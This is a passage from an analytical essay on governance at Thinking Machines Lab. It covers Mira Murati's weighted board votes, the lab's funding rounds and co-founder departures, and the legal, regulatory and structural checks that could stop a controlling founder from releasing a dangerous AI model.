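The departures may also have strengthened Murati's position among shareholders, because founders who leave early usually have to give back shares they have not yet earned. Suppose Murati owns 20 million shares and her five co-founders own 8 million each. These shares carry 100 votes each, and everyone else owns 40 million shares in total with one vote each. If Tulloch, Zoph and Metz then leave, Murati's share of the vote depends on how many shares they keep.

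| What the three keep | Murati's share of all votes |
|---|---|
| All their shares, with 100 votes each | 33% |
| A quarter of their shares, with 100 votes each | 47% |
| A quarter of their shares, with one vote each | 55% |

In the last case, losing three of her five co-founders would give Murati a majority. In the first, three people working for Meta and OpenAI would hold about 40 percent of the votes at a competitor. The holdings are invented, and the lab has not published its real holdings or its rules for departing founders. But the example shows why investors should care about those rules as well as the number of votes per share.

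### The round at $50 billion

The lab had started looking for more money in late 2025. It wanted up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. The $50 billion figure was a little over four times the lab's $12 billion valuation after the July round. The lab's only product when it sought this money was Tinker, a tool released in October that lets developers customise open AI models.

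That attempt failed. The news site Forkast puts the target at $50 billion to $60 billion and says the round collapsed early in 2026. The departures may not fully explain the failure, because people close to the lab told the newsletter Sources in mid-January that it had already been struggling to raise money for a couple of months. They said it lacked a clear product or business strategy. The newsletter added that the lab had not been training its own foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those its rivals sell.

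The failing round probably encouraged people to leave, and their departures made the round harder to complete. The former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had seen a chance to damage the lab's fundraising by hiring its best-known staff. This is speculation by someone outside both companies, but the tactic would work against any founder, however many votes she had.

Investors also had their best chance to ask for ordinary terms at this point, because the lab wanted billions of dollars, had one product, and had lost half of its co-founders. Garfinkle had predicted that investors would bring back traditional governance when a company like this performed poorly. Yet the reports describe investors who would not pay the price, and mention none who offered the money in exchange for a change to the board. A fund that doubts both the business and the founder's control can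 decline to invest without ever negotiating over votes.

Thinking Machines kept operating without that round, either on what remained of its $2 billion or on money it found elsewhere. No report describes it giving up control to do so.

### New products and a lower price

In May 2026 the lab still seemed to be in trouble, and Puck's *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery* (2026) judged that after 15 months it had little to show for its promise and capital. In June, Murati previewed what the lab calls interaction models. She also argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). That argument was awkward for her because she could reportedly outvote her whole board.

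On July 15, the lab released Inkling, an open-weights model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run or adapt it (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). The lab was also earning money by then. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, citing The Information, puts its annualised revenue in September at no less than a few hundred million dollars, mostly or entirely from selling businesses tools to customise AI models. This figure scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, so it is not what the lab had actually earned.

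The Information reported that September that the lab was negotiating a new round of $1 billion or more, with investors valuing the company at no less than $40 billion before their money went in. The news site later put the size of the round at $5 billion to $6 billion. Accel, which had invested in 2025, was in talks to lead the round, and Nvidia was in talks to supply about half the money. The Next Web reports that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks. A venture firm has an interest in telling its investors that one of its holdings has more than tripled in value, so the valuation is provisional until the round closes.

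If both valuations exclude the new investment, raising $5 billion means selling 11.1 percent of the company at $40 billion, compared with 9.1 percent at $50 billion. The lower valuation leaves existing shareholders with about two percentage points less of the company but barely changes the founding team's control. If the team owned half of the company before the round, it would own 44 percent afterwards and, at 100 votes per share, would still cast almost 99 percent of the votes.

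The round does not appear to have closed. On November 6, Nikita Statsenko (2026) wrote on the Russian business site RB.RU that the lab was still preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation. The article also says that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. That is a much larger loss than the one in January, but the figure has no second source, and it is unclear from what date the departures are counted. An automatically generated brief on the Chinese site DoNews (2026) says that the lab itself announced the fundraising on November 5, the same day it presented a new model, Inkling 2 Small, but the brief does not describe a completed deal either.

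There are no reports that the voting terms have changed or that anyone has asked to change them. Accel's interest is the best evidence that investors still accept them, since the firm had owned shares under those terms for more than a year and was apparently ready to lead a much larger investment. The evidence would be stronger if a new investor had been the one ready to lead, because Accel already had a stake to protect.

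This does not disprove Garfinkle's prediction that ordinary terms would return after poor results, because by September the results were no longer clearly poor. The lab had released its own model and had customers. A proper test would require Thinking Machines to run short of money while its business was doing badly, and that has not happened in public.

### The same sequence at Safe Superintelligence

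In a similar case, Meta reportedly approached Ilya Sutskever's lab, Safe Superintelligence, about a purchase in 2025. The lab stayed independent, and co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. Kahn and Goldman noted that the lab had still not released a model as of January 2026.

Nothing is public about who controls the votes at Safe Superintelligence, so it cannot serve as a comparison case with ordinary voting terms. Even so, Meta failed to buy either company and hired a co-founder from each instead, which makes the weighted vote look less important to what happened at Thinking Machines. A founder whom researchers want to follow can probably refuse a buyer without special voting rights.

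There is no obvious link at other labs between voting control and keeping co-founders. Wired mentions that Igor Babuschkin left xAI, which Elon Musk controlled. Sources pointed out in January 2026 that none of Anthropic's co-founders had ever quit, and they did not yet have their extra votes then. But Anthropic was far more successful than Thinking Machines, and its founders stood to become extremely rich by staying. The labs are too few and too different to separate the effect of voting rights from the effect of money.

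Thinking Machines shows that a founder can control the votes without controlling the company's future. Murati stayed in charge, and the lab stayed independent even though Meta and some of her colleagues wanted a deal. But she lost three of her five co-founders, and in the winter of 2025 investors would not agree to the price she wanted.

It is much harder to work out what an ordinary board would have done. Its directors might have sold the lab to Meta in 2025, before it had a product and long before anyone discussed a $40 billion price. They might have given Zoph the authority he wanted, and either kept him or lost Murati. They might also have backed Murati at every step, in which case her weighted vote made no difference. Investors therefore can't credit founder control for the $40 billion price or blame it for the departures.

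When the new round closes, outsiders may learn whether Murati's vote still outweighs all the others. A company normally has to amend its certificate of incorporation before it sells a new series of preferred stock, and the amended certificate should show her voting rights.

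## Who can hold a controlling founder to account for safety

The disputes at Thinking Machines were about strategy, money and staff, but a dispute about safety could affect people with no connection to the lab. Suppose a lab's safety staff test a new model, find that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and advise against releasing it. The founder disagrees. She has the same voting power on her board as was reported at Thinking Machines, and she plans to publish the model's weights in a week.

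If a controlling founder decides to release a model's weights despite a safety warning, the other directors can argue with her, but they would lose a vote. Anyone else who wants to prevent the harm needs to learn of the warning before the release and have the power to stop her. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back, and a court or regulator can only punish the lab or compensate victims.

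### What shareholders can sue over

Directors, officers and controlling shareholders do not owe fiduciary duties to the people a model might harm. A shareholder who sued over a model's release would have to show that the founder wronged the company, for example by exposing it to fines or driving away its customers.

Delaware courts rarely overturn a decision by directors who informed themselves and had no personal conflict of interest. A founder who read the safety report, questioned its authors and released the model anyway might well meet this standard. Most Delaware charters also free directors from paying damages for carelessness. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so the other directors would be fairly safe from liability if the founder had assured them that staff were exaggerating the risks.

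Shareholders have a better case when a board makes no real effort to monitor a serious risk. In 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the company's directors because, according to the complaint, the board had no system for overseeing food safety. A similar suit might succeed against the directors of a lab if they never discussed dangerous capabilities. It would probably fail if the directors had heard from the safety staff before the founder overruled them. Any damages would go to the company, not the victims.

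Directors may not knowingly break the law, even when it is profitable, so shareholders can also sue a founder who does so as a director. An AI safety statute can therefore give shareholders a claim they would otherwise lack.

In March 2025, four months before Murati's round closed, Delaware's Senate Bill 21 changed the state's rules on controlling shareholders. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that the state's Supreme Court upheld the changes in February 2026. The new definition of a controlling shareholder takes account of weighted board votes. If Murati owned most of a class of shares that alone elected her, and her seat carried most of the board's votes, she would be a controlling shareholder even with a small stake in the company. If all shareholders elected her together and she held less than a third of their votes, she normally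 would not be one, unless a contract let her fill the seat. She would still owe duties as a director and chief executive.

SB 21 also lets controlling shareholders protect deals that benefit them in particular. A court cannot block such a deal or award damages for breach of fiduciary duty if a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with the power to reject the deal, properly approves it. Approval by the disinterested shareholders has the same effect, although a controller who wants to buy out all the other shareholders needs both approvals. When a lab releases a model, all shareholders usually gain or lose in proportion to their shares, so SB 21 matters more when a founder sells the lab another company she owns than when she ignores her safety staff.

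Two of the changes do affect the example. First, a controlling shareholder does not owe damages in that capacity for carelessness alone. Second, shareholders can demand fewer company records than before, mainly formal documents such as minutes and papers that went to the board. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) welcomes this as a limit on "vexatious" demands. If the safety staff warned the founder in a chat message and she never passed it on, shareholders might be unable to get the message before suing.

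### What a public benefit corporation adds

A lab can make more room for safety by becoming a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic has. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to weigh profit, the named public benefit, and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. A founder who is a director would therefore have to consider people the lab might harm.

However, the statute gives those victims no right to sue. Under it, directors owe outsiders no duty based on the public benefit or on any interest that the company affects. A director also satisfies the balancing duty if her decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The founder could probably meet this standard by showing she had weighed the warning against the model's benefits to medical research.

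Only holders of at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty, though several may combine their holdings. At the $12 billion valuation of Thinking Machines' 2025 round, 2 percent was worth $240 million. An investor who put in the reported minimum of $50 million would have needed four others with equal stakes to join the suit. Albania, with $10 million, held less than a tenth of one percent. But at a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, which is about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83.

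*AI Governance*, an essay by the venture fund Variant, reports that no court has yet held a company to its public benefit. Shareholders have sued four listed Delaware public benefit corporations, but none of the suits concerned the duty to balance profit with other interests. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI might have produced a ruling on whether a lab's mission binds it, but the jury found that he had sued too late. Variant adds that the only remedy for breach of the balancing duty is an order to change course. To stop a release due in a week, a shareholder would have to get that order before the week ended.

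The form is more useful to a founder who wants to be careful, because shareholders would find it harder to complain that she had neglected their interests if she delayed a profitable model. Variant uses the classified-advertising site Craigslist to illustrate the risk in an ordinary company. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence its founders had used to protect the site's culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. But directors of an ordinary company can usually justify caution as good for the business, so the extra protection may be modest.

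Press coverage of Thinking Machines' launch described it as a public benefit corporation. Safe Superintelligence does not appear to have announced that it is one. A public benefit corporation must identify itself as one in the heading of its certificate, which also states its public benefit. Variant finds that many companies word this benefit too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach. Inflection's promise to improve "human well-being and productivity" did not stop Microsoft from hiring away its chief executive and most of its staff.

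A controlling founder may also be able to drop a lab's status as a public benefit corporation. Variant says this takes a simple majority of the shareholder vote unless the certificate of incorporation requires more. At a lab where the founding team has 100 votes per share, the team could probably supply that majority alone. Variant cites a study of the nineteen public benefit corporations trading on US markets, which found that only four required a larger majority to weaken their mission. It also says that Musk's xAI gave up the status within a year.

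### Laws on the most powerful models

American states have started to regulate developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Most of the obligations depend on revenue, so a lab with little revenue can be exempt from them even if it has billions of dollars in funding and a dangerous model.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who carries the main duties |
|---|---|---|
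| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
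| European Union's AI Act | Has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so a lab with nothing on sale can qualify. A lab like Thinking Machines could afford the training run. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or 7 percent of what Murati raised in 2025.

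Frontier developers of any size must publish a short report when they release a new model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The report need not include test results, so the founder in the example could publish a complete one without mentioning what her safety staff had found. The law would still bar her from making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways, including by helping with a biological weapon. But the law's section on penalties mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty a smaller one would face for breaking these rules.

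Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. If a framework ruled out releasing a model that could help make biological weapons, the founder would break the law by releasing one. The state's attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. The founder could also change the framework before the release, since the law lets a developer do so if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

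Thinking Machines will probably not meet the revenue test for 2026, because even in September its annualised revenue was reportedly only "no less than a few hundred million dollars". If its revenue passes $500 million in 2027, the extra duties will begin in January 2028. The test also counts the revenue of any company that controls the lab, is controlled by it, or shares its controller. It does not count the revenue of a minority investor without control, however large the investor is. If Meta had bought Thinking Machines, the lab would have passed the test immediately.

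The New York and Illinois laws closely resemble California's. New York originally planned penalties of up to $30 million, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments cut the maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments also adopted California's revenue test. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might learn of the safety staff's warning, but probably not within a week.

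The EU AI Act is the law most likely to apply to a lab without revenue. Providers of models trained with more computing power than the Act's threshold must notify the European Commission that the model qualifies, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act does not cover research before a model reaches the European market, and withdrawing a model would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

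None of the three state laws requires a regulator's permission before a model's release. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no California law sets a safety standard that models must meet before release. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that disclosure is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable for regulation in general, but disclosure is a weak check on a founder who already knows the risk and has accepted it.

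Events in 2026 increased support for stricter rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that a hacking incident at OpenAI fell outside SB 53, because the incidents companies must report under the law mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. On November 18, the state published recommendations for independent testing throughout development and deployment, safety standards for all AI companies, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as the state's next steps. If California enacted them, its government could stop the founder in the example, even if her lab had no revenue.

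The recommendations are not yet law, and new California bills normally take effect the following January. Companies may also challenge any resulting laws with federal support. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

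### Safety staff, customers and suppliers

The lab's own safety staff are the people most likely to learn of a danger in time. California's SB 53 protects employees at any frontier developer who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents as part of their job. If they reasonably believe the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the problem. The lab may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to silence them.

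The law's whistleblower protections are stronger than its financial penalties. An employee who sues has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the employee can recover legal fees.

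A researcher outside the safety team may have less protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Other employees can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but the founder's decision might not be a violation. The AI law's section on catastrophic risk does not protect disclosures to journalists, though publicity might be the only way to put pressure on the founder before the release.

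Large developers must let safety staff report concerns anonymously and must share those reports with their directors at least once a quarter. The rule does not require the company to show the founder a report that accuses her, so the other directors might learn something she had hoped to keep from them. But the report could reach them nearly three months after the release, and they would still lack the votes to act on it.

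An attorney general who received a warning in time would also have limited options. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties for specific failures but not forbid a release. The warning might still help, because an official could call the founder, alert federal agencies or look for another law that applies. A founder might also hesitate if she knew the government had a written record of the danger.

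Staff can resign in protest. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024, complaining publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Losing a respected researcher can hurt a lab's reputation, but it also removes someone who was arguing for caution. Employees also don't always want to slow down. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) says these employees rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast.

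Customers can refuse to buy from a lab they distrust, but a lab with no product has no customers. Even when a lab has sales, an open-weights release removes much of this leverage, because people can use the model without an account or a contract. Suppliers might have more power. A lab that rents computing power depends on the company that supplies it, and the rental contract could forbid dangerous uses. But Thinking Machines' contract terms are private, and Nvidia earns more when the lab buys more chips. No public report describes a supplier cutting off an AI lab over a decision to release a model.

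### Whether investors would ask for caution

If Murati's investors had kept a majority of the board, they could have stopped the release. Whether they would want to stop it depends on who bears the harm. Suppose releasing the model now would add $500 million to the value of a lab worth $12 billion, but carry a 1 percent chance of a disaster that bankrupts the lab and does $100 billion of damage to outsiders.

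Investors who own a sixth of the company gain about $83 million from the release. Their $2 billion stake has a 1 percent chance of becoming worthless, an expected loss of $20 million, so they still profit on average. Society's expected loss is more than $1.1 billion, over twice the company's total gain of about $500 million. A founder who cared only about her shares would make the same choice as her investors, so transferring control between them would not help.

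Real investors may care about more than the price of their shares, and some funders have sought influence to promote safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Fan and Nguyen report that Open Philanthropy's founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy was a donor, so it had no shares that would lose value if OpenAI delayed a product. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor.

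According to Variant, a majority of Meta's outside shareholders voted in 2024 to give the lead independent director more power over the board's agenda, but Mark Zuckerberg defeated the proposal with his super-voting shares. The vote shows that founder control can block investors who want a stronger check, though the proposal concerned oversight in general rather than the safety of AI models.

The evidence that investors press for speed is also limited. The Andreessen Horowitz partner on Zenefits' board urged faster hiring, and investors joined OpenAI's staff in pressing for Altman's return. But an investor can want an experienced chief executive back without wanting him to release a dangerous model. There seems to be no public record of an investor on an AI lab's board voting to stop a release on safety grounds, or to force one against the advice of safety staff. Board minutes are private,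 so such votes could easily have happened without outsiders knowing.

### What the labs and Murati have said

When Thinking Machines launched in 2025, it said on its website that it would prevent misuse of its models while giving users as much freedom as possible. It also promised to share safety methods with the industry and to help outside researchers by publishing code, data and descriptions of how its models should behave. These commitments concern research and products, and the company did not say in the statement who could stop a release if staff and the chief executive disagreed.

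In its 2024 launch statement, Safe Superintelligence said it planned to improve AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to have no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. In November 2025, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually. He may be right, since gradual release lets people find problems while systems are weaker. But the change shows how much the lab's approach to safety depends on his judgement.

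At a Bloomberg event in San Francisco on June 4, 2026, Murati said that governance and decision-making "should not hinge on one person" (*Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, interview transcript, 2026). She thought the industry talked too much about leaders' characters and too little about checks and balances, because even well-intentioned people can misjudge the consequences of a decision.

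Murati's experience at OpenAI gave her reasons to criticise both leaders and boards. She stood by the feedback she had given the directors about Altman, but said they had no plan for the transition after dismissing him. She believed OpenAI would probably have collapsed if she had not acted. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* adds that she regretted not pushing harder for information and openness at the time.

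Her main proposal was to give people outside the labs more knowledge and better tools so that they could judge AI systems for themselves instead of relying on an authority to approve them. She linked this to her own lab's more open approach. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers examine it without the lab's permission. In the biological weapon example, publishing them would also give the model to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Openness helps people discover mistakes, but it does not give anyone at the lab the power to stop them.

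Her argument applies to the board vote reported at her own company, Thinking Machines. She could reasonably reply that the company is small and a founder needs freedom early on, or that it has checks it has not made public.

### Giving someone else the power to stop a release

The simplest change would be to limit Murati's weighted vote. Delaware's statute refers to directors who have more or less than one vote "on any matter", so a certificate could apparently give a founder extra votes on some decisions and not on others. She could keep her majority on research, hiring and budgets, but have only one vote on whether to release a model that had failed a named safety test. The certificate would also have to require a board vote before such a release, because otherwise she could approve it herself as chief executive. This should not make money harder to raise, because it takes nothing from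 investors. But it would leave the decision to directors who might share the founder's financial interest in releasing the model.

Variant recommends giving a veto to a separate body that does not profit from the company. It would hold its own class of shares, and the certificate would list the decisions it could block, such as a sale of the company or the release of a model above a stated level of risk. If the certificate is properly drafted, nobody can remove the veto without that body's consent. In the example, the safety staff could take their report to this body, which could stop the release that week. Anthropic's trust is the closest existing arrangement, but Variant says it appears to have no right to block a release.

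The certificate would need to define precisely when the veto can be used. A court can decide whether a lab skipped a required evaluation much more easily than whether a model was good for humanity. The certificate would also have to protect the people who hold the veto from being removed. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted until 2025, when Unilever moved the business into a new company, Magnum, which removed the independent directors even though they still had their powers on paper.

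Variant expects investors to accept a short, fixed list of vetoes more readily than an open-ended one. Even a short list would deter some buyers, who would not want a company whose products an outside body could block. A fund counting on an acqui-hire might therefore offer less for the company's shares. The price would probably fall less if the veto covered only dangerous releases and not a sale of the company.

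A lab could go further and put a foundation in control, as some large companies have done. Variant gives these figures.

| Company | Who controls it | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | A foundation | 28% | 77% |
| Hershey (chocolate) | A charitable trust | 8% | 81% |
| Patagonia (clothing) | A purpose trust | 2% | 100% |

A foundation with a small stake has less to gain from a risky release than investors or a founder who owns much of the company. But the OpenAI foundation's stake, which Variant puts at about $130 billion, gives it a strong interest in the company's commercial success. Even a body with no stake needs someone to supervise it. When Hershey's trust tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general had to go to court to stop the sale, because no other shareholder had enough votes to block it.

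Foundation control is expensive for a lab that needs venture capital. Research that Variant cites found that foundation-owned companies earn about as much as similar investor-owned ones, take less risk and survive longer. But venture funds eventually need to sell their shares, and Hershey turned down a $23 billion offer in 2016. Funds that rely on a few enormous successes may also not want a company that takes less risk. Patagonia's founder could give away control because he had never taken outside money. Variant, itself an investor, ranks these designs by cost but doesn't estimate how much any of them would reduce a lab's price, so its ranking is an informed opinion.

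A sunset clause like the one Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed should make fundraising easier, because investors who dislike permanent control would welcome it, but the founder would have to give up that control. For safety, it would make more sense to end the founder's extra votes before the lab begins training a model above an agreed computing threshold than after a fixed number of years, since a ten-year limit would do nothing about a dangerous release in the third year. Once the votes expired, though, control would pass to the other directors and shareholders, who might be no more cautious than the founder.

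Fan and Nguyen want the law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board, similar to the audit committee that US listed companies must have. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend safety rules to the full board, arrange regular audits and supervise how managers followed them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) keep a public list of suitable candidates.

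Supporters of a legally required safety committee acknowledge that it would cost startups money they need for building models, but consider the expense justified. Three directors and an audit would be a minor cost for a lab with $2 billion, but much harder to pay for at a startup with a few million. The requirement would also spare a careful founder from explaining to investors why her lab had a committee and its rivals did not.

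The committee would probably learn of the warning before the release, unlike most of the outsiders who might act on it. But in Fan and Nguyen's proposal, the committee makes recommendations to the full board, where a founder with a weighted vote could reject them. To stop her, the committee would need the final say on dangerous releases, and its members would need protection from dismissal. Delaware law already lets a company's certificate of incorporation give some of the board's powers to other people, so a lab could grant the committee that authority without a new law.

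At Thinking Machines, Murati could block any of these changes at the board. If she wanted a change, she and the founding team could probably supply all the votes it needed, although investors with protective provisions might be able to object.
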